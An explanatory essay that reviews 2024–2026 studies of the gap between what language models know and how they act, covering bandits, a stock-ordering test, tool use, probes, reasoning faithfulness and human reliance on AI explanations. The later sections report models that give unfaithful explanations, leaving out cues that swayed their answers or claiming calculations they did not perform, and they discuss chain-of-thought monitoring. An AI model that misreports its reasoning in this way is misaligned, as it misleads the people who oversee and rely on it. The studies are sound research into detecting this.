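*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) tests calculating and choosing separately. A model repeatedly had to pick one of two other agents to do a job. Without help, it got stuck with the worse agent in 50.0% of runs. Giving it the UCB formula cut this to 23.3%, and giving it scores already calculated with the formula cut it to zero. With the scores, its total loss compared with always picking the better agent was 9.9, almost the same as the 9.8 of a program that applied the formula directly. This model acted well on scores it was given, whereas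 Gemma often did not act on correct scores it had calculated itself. The results may differ because, with only two agents to choose from, the model had few untried options to avoid.

Besides being reluctant to try new options, models can make poor use of the data they already have. Harris and Slivkins (2026), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested exploring new options and choosing from past data separately. When models only had to pick the best option from past data, all of them did worse than linear regression, a basic statistical method. They were more useful for exploring large sets of options with meaningful descriptions, because they could suggest promising candidates.

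### Twenty-six weeks of ordering stock

In most real decisions, a bad result can come either from misreading the situation or from reading it correctly and choosing badly. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) describes a test designed to separate the two. A model manages the stock of an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks. Each week it sees a dashboard of stock levels, sales, freight prices, port waiting times and supplier ratings, and it must write a rationale before its order goes through.

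Sea freight costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks by the usual route. Air freight costs $15 and takes one week. Each unit of unmet demand costs $20, and each unit in stock or in transit costs $1 a week. Six hidden conditions can change: demand, the supplier, the freight market, the port, product quality and the Suez Canal. The model has data only on their symptoms, some of which are misleading. For example, a false alarm at the canal causes the same collapse in ship traffic as the first week of a real closure. The model's actions don't affect these conditions, so the disruptions in a given scenario are the same for every policy.

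Deb and Krishnan compare each model with two fixed policies. The simple policy ignores the symptoms and orders enough to bring the stock, including goods in transit, up to a constant target. Weekly demand averages 20 units with a standard deviation of 4, and the policy covers four weeks of demand, so the target is 4 × 20 + 1.67 × 4 × √4, or about 93 units. The second term is a safety margin.

The reference policy receives the same weekly data as the model. It calculates the probability of each hidden condition, simulates about 200 possible futures and chooses the action that costs least across them. In some earlier tests, the reference policy had access to the hidden facts, so a model that hadn't identified a problem looked the same as one that had identified it but failed to act.

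The skill score is the share of the possible saving that a model achieves:

skill = (cost of simple policy − cost of model) / (cost of simple policy − cost of reference policy)

In one scenario, the simple policy, which ignores the symptoms, cost $9,101. Claude Sonnet 5's decisions cost $8,539, and the reference policy cost $6,932. The model therefore saved $562 relative to the simple policy, while the reference policy saved $2,169, so the model's skill score was 562/2,169, or 0.26. A score of 0 means the model did no better than the simple policy, and a negative score means it did worse. Scores above 1 are possible because the reference policy does not always find the cheapest course.

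Four models each ran 50 scenarios:

| Model | Disruptions detected | Average delay (weeks) | Mean skill | Median skill | Scenarios cheaper than the simple policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 40 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 0.15 | 28 |

The models detected disruptions about equally well, but their skill differed widely. The two with the lowest skill detected them slightly faster. DeepSeek's median is positive but its mean is negative, so some very expensive runs pull its mean down.

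In the scenario with a skill of 0.26, Claude Sonnet 5 responded too little. It recognised port congestion in week 16 and skipped its sea order. The congestion lasted until week 24 while demand rose. By week 22 the shelves had been empty for two weeks, but the model still ordered nothing because it counted 104 units in transit as cover, even though they were held up by the congestion it had identified. The run ended with four weeks of empty shelves, which cost $660 to $823 per week. The reference policy kept placing modest orders, which arrived as the port cleared.

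DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the opposite mistake when the canal closed for two weeks. It identified the closure correctly, then fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in extra units and ordered 80 more when 117 were already on the way. Those 197 units equaled about ten weeks of normal demand. The model kept paying holding costs after the canal reopened, and its skill in that scenario was −1.45.

The same model can fail in both ways. In all nine scenarios where Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than the simple policy, its air freight alone cost more than the whole gap between its costs and the policy's. About nine in ten of those air orders coincided with a real disruption, so it was mostly overreacting to real problems. Deb and Krishnan did not break down costs for Grok and DeepSeek, so the explanation that those models paid too much for protection rests on reading individual runs.

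GPT-5.4 tended not to use protective measures. In 63% of the scenarios with quality failures, it never ordered an inspection, although it mentioned the problem in its rationales. Skipping the inspection may not always be a mistake, because an inspection costs $40 and each defective unit costs $15 to rework. At the worst defect rate, 6%, a batch of 20 units contains 1.2 defects on average, which cost $18 to rework. The inspection therefore costs more than it saves unless the batch is much larger or stock is so short that every unit matters.

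Deb and Krishnan also report a knowing-doing rate, the share of correctly diagnosed disrupted weeks in which stock still ran out. It was between 24% and 34% overall, and between 34% and 43% in scenarios with long disruptions. The rate is an imperfect measure of the gap between diagnosis and action, because a model that overbuys seldom runs out of stock. Grok has the best rate and Claude Sonnet 5 the worst, although their costs suggest the reverse.

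The severity of a disruption also distorts the rate. Claude Sonnet 5 ran out of stock in 34% of the disrupted weeks it diagnosed but only 19% of those it missed, and the other three models showed the same pattern. This is probably because severe disruptions are both easier to notice and harder to withstand. A model can also run out of stock because of an order it placed weeks earlier. Deb and Krishnan acknowledge these problems and do not rank the models by this rate.

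The detection figures are weaker evidence of understanding than they appear to be. Another model graded the rationales and was instructed to count a plain report of a symptom as naming the problem. False alarms did not lower the score, so a model that named all six problems every week would have been credited with detecting each one immediately.

Acting well also requires knowing how long a problem is likely to last. The reference policy used the exact odds, such as an 85% chance each week that congestion would continue, while the models had only a verbal description. Part of the shortfall that Deb and Krishnan attribute to acting may come from poor predictions. Naming a disruption may also be easier than managing one, and a difference in difficulty could explain any single dissociation. The low scores of Grok and DeepSeek are still striking because the simple policy beat them on average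 without using the symptoms.

### Choosing which tools to use

Agents also have to decide when to use tools, such as a search engine or a weather service. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 1,076 tasks. Some tasks required tools, some required none, and some required them for only part of the work. In one condition, the models could only say which tools a task needed. In the other, they carried out the task, and the researchers recorded which tools the models used.

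The gap is the share of tasks where a model names the right tools but uses the wrong ones, minus the share where it names the wrong tools but uses the right ones. On tasks that required tools, these shares were 43.87% and 1.29% for the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B, a gap of 42.58 points. The gap almost disappeared in the version that reasons at length before answering, where the shares were 4.31% and 2.35%, a difference of 1.96 points.

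The improvement did not extend to every model or task. DeepSeek R1 also reasons at length, but its gap on the same tasks was 44.51 points. On tasks that required no tools, reasoning increased Claude Sonnet 4.5's gap from 8.55 to 33.67 points. The model recognised more often that it needed no tool, but still called one.

A large gap can also reflect better knowledge, because the gap is accuracy at naming tools minus accuracy at using them. On the mixed tasks, GPT-5 named the right tools 81.5% of the time and used the right ones 9.0% of the time, a gap of 72.55 points. GPT-4o was right only 5.7% of the time at each, so its gap was exactly zero. GPT-5 had a far larger gap even though it used the right tools slightly more often.

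Using a tool that seems unnecessary may not be a poor decision either. On the tasks that supposedly needed no tools, GPT-5 avoided them 59% of the time and passed 61%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning avoided tools at most 15% of the time and passed 96%. The models differ in other ways too, but the extra calls may have helped Claude check its answers. If so, its actions were more sensible than its stated judgment that it needed no tool.

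### Acting on a stated probability

In several studies, models acted much as their stated beliefs implied. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts in sequence. Success paid $1 and failure cost $1, so to maximize its average profit, a model should accept any contract it has more than a 50% chance of completing. They chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half of them.

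All the models were overconfident, but their choices were approximately rational given their own estimates. At an estimated 70% chance of success, the expected gain is 0.70 − 0.30 = $0.40, so the model accepts. If its real chance is 50%, it will break even on average. More accurate estimates would therefore help it more than choices that match its estimates more closely.

After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. But its stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate. Barkan and colleagues interpret this gap as risk aversion, which they estimated from the same choices they were testing for consistency. The gap could also mean that the model's stated confidence no longer guided its decisions.

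*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that requires no assumptions about a model's preferences. Models were given descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a disease. In a separate session, they chose whether to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability sums up everything the model has inferred about the patient, knowing its decision as well should not help predict whether the patient has the disease.

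A model might give two groups of patients the same 30% probability of illness but diagnose only the first group. If more people in the first group turn out to be ill, the model must have based its decisions on information that its stated probability left out. Yamin, Tang and colleagues found such extra information in the decisions for all 16 combinations of model setting and medical task.

Knowing a model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by only about 5% to 6% on average for the strongest models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout. In 15 of the 16 combinations, the choices were also compatible with the rule that a higher stated probability should never make the model less inclined to act as if the patient is ill. Where decisions and statements didn't match, the decisions contained information missing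 from the statements, which is the reverse of the usual knowing-doing gap.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models could often state their uncertainty accurately but made decisions as if mistakes carried almost no penalty, even when the penalties were severe.

The two findings are compatible, because a model can respond to probabilities and still ignore the stakes. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and declining to answer earns nothing. A model should answer when it is more than 50% confident. If a wrong answer loses 9 points instead, the threshold rises to 90%. A model that keeps answering at 70% confidence will lose 0.3 × 9 − 0.7 = 2 points on average. It is still more likely to answer when it is more confident, so it could pass the test that Yamin, Tang and colleagues used. In the database example, such a model might estimate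 a 20% risk of failure and choose the weekend move however bad a failure would be.

### How far training closes the gap

Having a model reason before it acts often helps, even without further training. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a simulated grid of rooms, reasoning reduced the measured gap between belief and action from 0.467 to 0.268 without improving the model's estimate of its situation.

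Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on their own rationales. The models wrote their reasoning before pressing a button, and the payouts served as the reward. Training narrowed the gap between both models' payouts and what they would have earned by always pressing the best button. The smaller model also explored more and copied frequent actions less. When its history contained at most ten repeats of an action, it copied the most frequent one 35% of the time, down from 70%. A model trained without written reasoning did barely as well as an untrained model that reasoned first.

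Training can also reward exploration directly. Adding 1 point for every new button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. In noughts and crosses, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the method raised the small model's average result against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75.

It is less clear how far this training narrowed the knowing-doing gap. The paper's abstract says the gap narrowed, but the 87% and 21% figures come from the 27-billion-parameter model, and the researchers trained only the two smaller models. Those models may have chosen better because their reasoning improved, they followed it more closely, or both.

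The small models that Yamin and colleagues tested often contradicted the probabilities they had just stated. The researchers tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Each example paired the model's own earlier probability with the action that follows from it under the stated costs. The examples did not use the actual outcomes, so the training taught consistency rather than accuracy.

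With written reasoning alone, three of the six models still made contradictory decisions 5% to 8% of the time. Training on worked calculations cut this to under 2% when the problem used a familiar format. The benefit carried over well to new subjects but less well to new ways of presenting the costs, such as bets or insurance. When training left out one type of presentation, three models did worse on it than they had before training. These models had learned part of the procedure as a response to particular wording.

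The researchers also tested whether models detect when a missing cost prevents a decision. Answering without written reasoning, the untrained models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. After training, they did so in at least 85%. But a single model had trouble doing both jobs, spotting missing information and making the decision. For five of the six models, the best arrangement used one trained copy to check that the problem was complete and another to decide, and it got 88% to 99% of cases right from start to finish. In the database case, the first copy would request the cost of a failed weekend before the second chose a plan.

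### Learning to describe and learning to act

One explanation for the knowing-doing gap is that pretraining, a model's initial training, rewards it for predicting text. To predict a textbook well, the model must be able to describe good decisions, but it never has to make them and receive the results. On this view, a model learns to act well only from feedback on the results of its own decisions.

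The habit of copying frequent actions supports the first part of this explanation. Repeating a common pattern is often a good way to predict text, and Schmied and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from pretraining. The explanation would also predict the improvement after reinforcement learning.

Methods other than feedback on results also work. Schmied and colleagues trained the small Gemma model to imitate 32,000 games played by UCB. It learned to play about as well as UCB, even when the examples showed only button presses, without reasoning. Yamin and colleagues reduced contradictions without using outcomes. In the test with two agents, supplying the scores removed the problem without training.

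Reinforcement learning doesn't close the gap in every task. DeepSeek R1's developers used it to train the model's reasoning, yet R1 had the largest gap of all 18 models on tasks that required tools. Rewarding a model for solving problems may not teach it to call the right tool.

A better-supported explanation is that a model needs training on the action itself, through examples or rewards. Books and websites probably contain many more descriptions of UCB than records of people following it press by press. That would explain why a model can recite the rule but fail to use it. This remains a conjecture because none of these studies examined the pretraining data.

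Whether to use examples or rewards depends on what is available. The reference policy in the stock-ordering test could generate thousands of good decisions for a model to imitate. A company moving its database has no such policy, and a single move gives too little feedback to learn from. Simulated moves could provide more practice, but only if their risks and costs resembled the company's own.

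## What probes of models' internal states show

A model can work something out without reporting it, so its written answers do not always show whether it misread a situation or read it correctly and chose badly. Researchers therefore also examine the model's internal states.

### Reading information and using it

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. A linear probe estimates a fact from these numbers by multiplying each one by a fixed weight and adding up the results. Researchers choose the weights using cases where they know the fact, leave the language model unchanged, and test the probe on new cases.

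Information that a probe can read may not affect what the model does. Imagine a model whose hidden state has only two numbers. The first is the risk that the weekend plan will fail. The second is 1 if the prompt lists the weekend plan first and 0 if it doesn't, and the model picks the weekend plan whenever this number is 1. A probe with weights of 1 and 0 reads the risk perfectly, but raising the risk from 5% to 50% inside the model would not change its choice. To show that a model uses information, researchers have to change that information inside the model and see whether the model's action changes.

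A probe can also compute something that the model itself never computed. If the hidden state only stores ten sales figures, a linear probe can learn to average them. A linear probe can't do much more than that, but a more complex one could, which is the main reason for keeping probes simple.

### Hidden facts in strategic games

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on games where players must infer something hidden. In the simplest game, two players repeatedly choose A or B at the same time and score points from a payoff table. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model must estimate. The other games were a three-player poker game and The Chameleon, in which every player but one knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and the player who doesn't know the word tries to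 blend in.

The probes predicted five facts from the model's hidden state just before it chose an action. The researchers also asked the model for each fact directly. The probes were more accurate than the model's answers for four of the five facts: the opponent's strategy, the opponent's poker card, the identity of the chameleon, and the game's equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone).

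The secret word was the exception, because the models stated it more accurately than the researchers could decode it. An ordinary probe did not suit this task, so the researchers compared the hidden state with the model's internal representation of each candidate word. They attribute the lower decoding accuracy to this cruder method.

The comparison favours the probes in one respect. For the two-player games, the researchers trained the probes on about 2,600 games but gave the models no examples. The opponents' probabilities of playing A were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so after an opponent plays A once, the best estimate of its probability of playing A is (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 67%. A model that reports the observed frequency will answer 100%. A probe can learn to make this adjustment from its training games, so part of its advantage may come from being trained on how the researchers set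 up the opponents.

To check whether the probes themselves were inferring the answers, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of linear predictor on the raw information in the prompt, such as past actions and payoffs. This predictor came close to the probe at predicting the opponent's strategy, which requires little more than counting past actions. It did no better than chance at predicting the equilibrium or which of two described types the opponent was, while the probe did clearly better. A weighted sum of the raw information cannot produce these answers, so the model must have done some of the computation. It may still have computed only quantities that help predict the equilibrium, rather than the equilibrium itself.

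### What the models could have earned

The researchers then calculated which action had the highest expected payoff under each decoded belief. In about 95% of the two-player games, this action would have earned more on average than the model's own play. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect knowledge of the opponent's strategy scores 100, Llama scored 34 but would have scored about 97 by acting on its decoded belief. The models also made poor use of the beliefs they stated in words, so this result does not depend on the probes.

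The 95% figure counts any improvement, however small. The researchers averaged the model's payoff over its probabilities of choosing A and B, so a model that chose the better action 90% of the time would still count as falling short. Their conclusion held when they used only the model's most likely action, but the scores of 34 and 97 show the size of the gap better.

Beliefs about the opponent are also irrelevant to the best choice in about half of these games. The payoffs were random, so in a quarter of the games A is better whatever the opponent does, and in another quarter B is. In one prompt in the paper, B yields 9.6 or 7.9, depending on the opponent's action, and A yields 4.2 or 4.4. A model that chooses A there has failed to compare the payoffs, whatever its beliefs about the opponent.

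Some of the errors came from the labels. Llama often gave the best action a probability above 90% when it was labeled A, but a much lower one when it was labeled B. Llama still favored the letter A when the researchers listed B first.

To test whether the decoded beliefs affected the models' choices, the researchers pushed the hidden state in the direction the probe associated with a particular belief. In about 70% of trials in the two-player games, compared with 50% by chance, this moved the model's choices towards those it made when the belief was true. In poker, it had no clear effect on gpt-oss. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' actions more but did not reliably raise their payoffs.

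All three models had to answer with a single letter, without written reasoning. GPT-5.4 mini, tested in the same way, did much better. Acting on its stated beliefs would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason before answering, showed little of the preference for particular letters.

A model can also act well without the belief that a probe is meant to detect. In a harder version of the game, the models had to infer the opponent's type from two payoff tables. The probes' accuracy fell, in some cases nearly to chance, but Llama chose the best action 94% of the time. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that it may have worked directly from the opponent's past actions and the payoffs, without determining the opponent's type.

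### Belief and action in a grid world

Okcu and colleagues studied gpt-oss-20b in a 9-by-9 maze, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model saw the whole maze before each move but had no record of earlier moves. Probes estimated its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The position probe was a small neural network rather than a linear probe.

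To judge whether a move fitted the decoded belief, the researchers also needed to know the model's preferences. They inferred these from its behaviour by assigning each situation a value, chosen so that the model tended to make moves that led to higher values. Their belief-action gap is the expected value of the best move under the decoded belief minus the expected value of the move the model made.

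For example, suppose the decoded belief gives a 70% chance that the model is in square X and a 30% chance that it is in square Y. Moving up is worth 4 from X and 1 from Y, while moving right is worth 1 from X and 5 from Y. The expected value of moving up is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1, and that of moving right is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2. If the model moves right, the gap is 0.9. Someone who knew the square before moving could expect 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.3, which is 1.2 more than moving up without knowing it. The total expected loss is therefore 0.9 + 1.2 = 2.1.

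The table compares moves that the researchers forced the model to make before reasoning with moves it made after reasoning. The first three rows cover all 3,194 decisions, and the last two cover situations that were not in the probes' training data.

| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the exact situation | 0.214 | 0.314 |
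| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Position decoded exactly | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Position decoded to within one square | 95.5% | 60.8% |

The model's moves fitted its decoded beliefs better after reasoning, although those beliefs had become less precise.

But a less precise belief can shrink the gap by itself. If the chances of X and Y in the example were 50% each, moving up would be worth 2.5 and moving right 3.0, so the gap for moving right would fall from 0.9 to zero even though the move and the model's preferences hadn't changed. The total loss is a useful check because it includes both parts. It fell by about 15% overall and by only 4% in situations new to the probes.

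The inferred preferences are another weak point. The researchers fitted them separately before and after reasoning. The fitted preferences predicted 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. If the fitted preferences barely predict the model's moves, many moves will seem to contradict them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the inferred preferences fitting the model better after reasoning.

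Asking the model simple questions gives more direct evidence of a gap. In three cases, the model moved into a wall although it correctly answered, in a separate session, that the way was blocked. These cases were selected from failures, so they can't show how often this happens. The model's answers were also more accurate than the probes, which is the reverse of the pattern in the strategic games. In 15 situations, the model correctly reported every neighbouring wall, while the probes' accuracy ranged from 73% to 100% depending on the direction. One likely reason is that the prompt shows the walls, whereas a player has to infer an opponent's strategy.

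### When the choice settles

To find out when the model chose a move, Okcu and colleagues interrupted its reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and forced it to answer. They counted the choice as settled at the earliest point after which the preferred move never changed. The median settling point was 49% of the way through the reasoning. The average probability of the model's final move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter.

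In 753 of the 1,276 decisions, the researchers could identify a sentence that committed to the final move. The model's preference had settled before that sentence in all but one of these cases, typically 523 tokens earlier. But in most decisions, the model had already begun to discuss possible moves in writing by the time its preference settled. The preference settled before any move had been mentioned as an option in only 37% of decisions.

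The researchers could identify when the model settled on a move only by looking back over its finished reasoning, so the model could still have changed its choice after that point. In 8.9% of cases where the model gave its final move a probability above 0.9, it later switched away from that move at least once.

Changes in the model's preferred move seldom came from correcting a mistake about the maze. The researchers recorded 682 such changes and asked the model six questions about its situation before and after each one. An answer went from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, in only 14 cases. All six answers stayed correct in 66 of the 161 cases where the model switched from a good move to a bad one.

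The written reasoning still had a strong influence on the move. The researchers attached part of the reasoning from one decision to the prompt from another in which the model had chosen differently. The model gave the move that matched the added reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move it had originally made. Adding a single sentence that called the second-favourite move correct changed the preferred move every time when the model's probability for its eventual move was below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when it was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed it in 9.6% of cases.

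Editing the hidden state had much less effect. Pushing it in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a push of the same size in a random direction. Replacing the whole hidden state for the last 12 tokens of reasoning produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases. A probe could read how decided the model was at this same place, so being able to read a state does not guarantee control over the choice. Okcu and colleagues note that other edits might work better.

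The transplants show that a model can act on what it has written, but not that the writing describes how it reached its choice, since the model also followed sentences the researchers had made up.

### Whether models describe their own choices truthfully

A model's explanation can be correct but unfaithful, describing a valid method that the model didn't use. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. If the estimate is between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1.

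The school method does give 95, so the model explained a correct way to do the sum, but not the way it had used. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations written by people but had to find its own way of doing them. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers may have done something similar when they explained their choice of stockings.

Anthropic also found that when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its written step of taking the square root of 64 matched a step inside the model. But when asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. These are a few examples from one model, and the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts.

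In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) tested faithfulness without looking inside the model. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the answer a cue suggested, they checked its chain of thought for an acknowledgement that the cue had influenced it. The table gives the share of switched answers with such an acknowledgement.

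| Cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best model not trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside the answer | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for the answer | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as the model's own | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The models trained to reason were much more open about most cues, but none reliably admitted changing an answer because a user had asked "Are you sure?" The test probably understates the models' honesty a little, because 1% to 5% of answers changed even without a cue, compared with the 10% to 30% that typically changed with one. If a cue appears to change 10% of answers, up to half of those changes could be due to chance, and a model that doesn't mention the cue in those cases is being truthful.

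Training may explain part of the difference between the two kinds of model. Chua and Evans asked GPT-4o to score pairs of responses that had followed the same cue, and it gave higher scores to those that left out the cue's influence. A model trained on such scores could learn to leave it out too. They call this evidence indirect because they had no access to the developers' reward models.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that omitting a cue does not make an explanation false. It argues that a model's computation is so spread out that any explanation in words has to leave things out, and that hint tests may misclassify incomplete explanations as unfaithful. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as deception, but in these tests the omitted cue changed the answer. Some responses also gave false reasons. In one, a model that had correctly linked an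 ancient temple-mound culture to the Mississippians attributed it to the Hohokam after the professor did, and presented this as a fact.

More recent models vary widely in how often they acknowledge hints that influenced their answers. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave similar hints to 12 open reasoning models and found acknowledgement rates between 39.7% and 89.9%. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answer would miss most of them. The exact rates are uncertain because Young also reports that three ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

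The newest study, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (September 2026), used a different test. Models explained their answers by making a small edit to the input that should change the answer, and the researchers checked whether it did. In the database case, a model's explanation might be that it would have chosen the staged move if the company could not restore its old system. Running the case with that change in a fresh session would test the claim. Larger models produced successful edits more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success.

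Young found that a model's family and training predicted its honesty about hints better than its size did. The two results are compatible because a model can know what would change its answer without volunteering what did change it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) found the same gap within individual models. Even after training on example explanations, the models struggled to state factors they had correctly identified as influential.

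Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful to someone monitoring a model. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the AI evaluation organisation METR accepts that readers cannot take a chain of thought at face value, but its experiments suggest the text may contain enough information to monitor models in practice. METR compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad that a model uses for tasks needing memory or planning. The grid-world transplants fit this view, since changing the written reasoning usually changed the move.

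### Right about the world but wrong about the choice

An unfaithful explanation can still help its reader judge the decision. If the model's explanation for choosing the weekend move is that speed mattered most, the company can check whether that move is faster and whether speed is worth the risk. Both questions are about the plans, so the company can answer them without knowing what went on inside the model.

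However, the explanation is a poor guide to what the model will do next. Suppose the model picks whichever plan is listed first 80% of the time and then gives a good reason for it. It will usually praise the speed of the weekend move when that plan comes first, and the safety of the staged move when the order is reversed. Everything it says about the plans may be true, but if the company replies that speed no longer matters, the company will be responding to a reason that had no effect on the choice.

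The same problem limits what a company can learn from a model's post-mortem. The model may correctly conclude that the plan failed for lack of a rehearsal, but this doesn't show that it overlooked rehearsals when it chose the plan. It may have represented the risk accurately but not used that information in its choice, as the probes suggest can happen. In that case, a reminder about rehearsals would give the model information it already had.

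Changing the suspected cause is a better test than asking for another explanation. The company could give two fresh sessions the same brief, with the plans in opposite orders. A model with this habit will recommend different plans in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of such pairs. A few more pairs would show whether the recommendation follows the order. The company could then test the stated reason the same way, by changing how much speed matters.

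## Whether good explanations raise people's trust in bad decisions

The manager who has to approve the database move will usually see the model's recommendation together with its reasons. If the model explains better than it decides, some bad plans will come with good reasons, and the manager may approve them because of those reasons. Researchers test whether people do this by giving volunteers advice from an AI system and varying what comes with it.

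### Measuring reliance

Trust is a belief that a system will help, while reliance is what a person does with its advice. People rely on a system appropriately if they follow its advice when it is correct and reject it when it is incorrect. Overreliance means following incorrect advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. To measure either, researchers must count the cases where the AI is right separately from those where it is wrong.

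*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) uses a strict version of these measures. Each person answers alone, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final one, and the researchers count only the cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Suppose the AI is right in 60 of 100 such cases and wrong in 40. If the person switches to the AI's answer in 45 of the 60 and 10 of the 40, underreliance is 15/60 and overreliance is 10/40, or 25% each. Neither rate can be calculated from the overall switching rate of 55% alone.

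Many studies don't ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. They record only whether the final answer matches the AI's, which overstates reliance because some people would have given the same answer without help.

A convincing explanation should make people rely more on a decision only if such explanations accompany right decisions more often than wrong ones. Suppose a model's decisions are right 70% of the time, and it gives convincing explanations for 90% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. Then 63% of all decisions (0.70 × 0.90) are right and convincingly explained, and 24% (0.30 × 0.80) are wrong and convincingly explained. A manager who hears a convincing explanation should be 63/87, or about 72%, confident in the decision, barely more than the original 70%. A weak explanation is more informative, because it lowers the probability that the decision is right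 to 7/13, or about 54%.

### Explanations that make every answer more convincing

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictitious AI system called Theta. The researchers had prepared the answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity so that half were wrong. Each answer included an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

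| What came with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Had a follow-up question when the AI was wrong | People's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 65.3% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 27.6% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 47.1% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 25.6% | 51.5% |

An explanation on its own made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. It also made them much less likely to want to ask anything further, even when the answer was wrong. The levels of agreement are less informative than how much they changed when an explanation was added, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Many participants would have picked the wrong answer anyway, which is probably why, without an explanation, they agreed with wrong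 answers more often than right ones.

Explanations still raised people's overall accuracy slightly, because people gained more when the AI was right than they lost when it was wrong. The best format therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If the rates in the table stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, sources alone would work best when the AI was right less than about 57% of the time, and sources with an explanation would work best above that. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, people given both would be right about 74% of the time, but they could reach 90% by always agreeing. Underreliance would then cause more errors than overreliance.

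Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, refuting the answers they were meant to support. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which puts the share at just under half. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers with these explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, so some of this difference may come from the questions themselves.

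*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that explanations did little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers showed 301 people questions with answers and explanations from three older models, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. On the multiple-choice questions, people generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. This mistake is partly understandable for people used to better answers, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure.

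That excuse does not apply to a second measure, which is how often a randomly chosen right answer receives higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right answer 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

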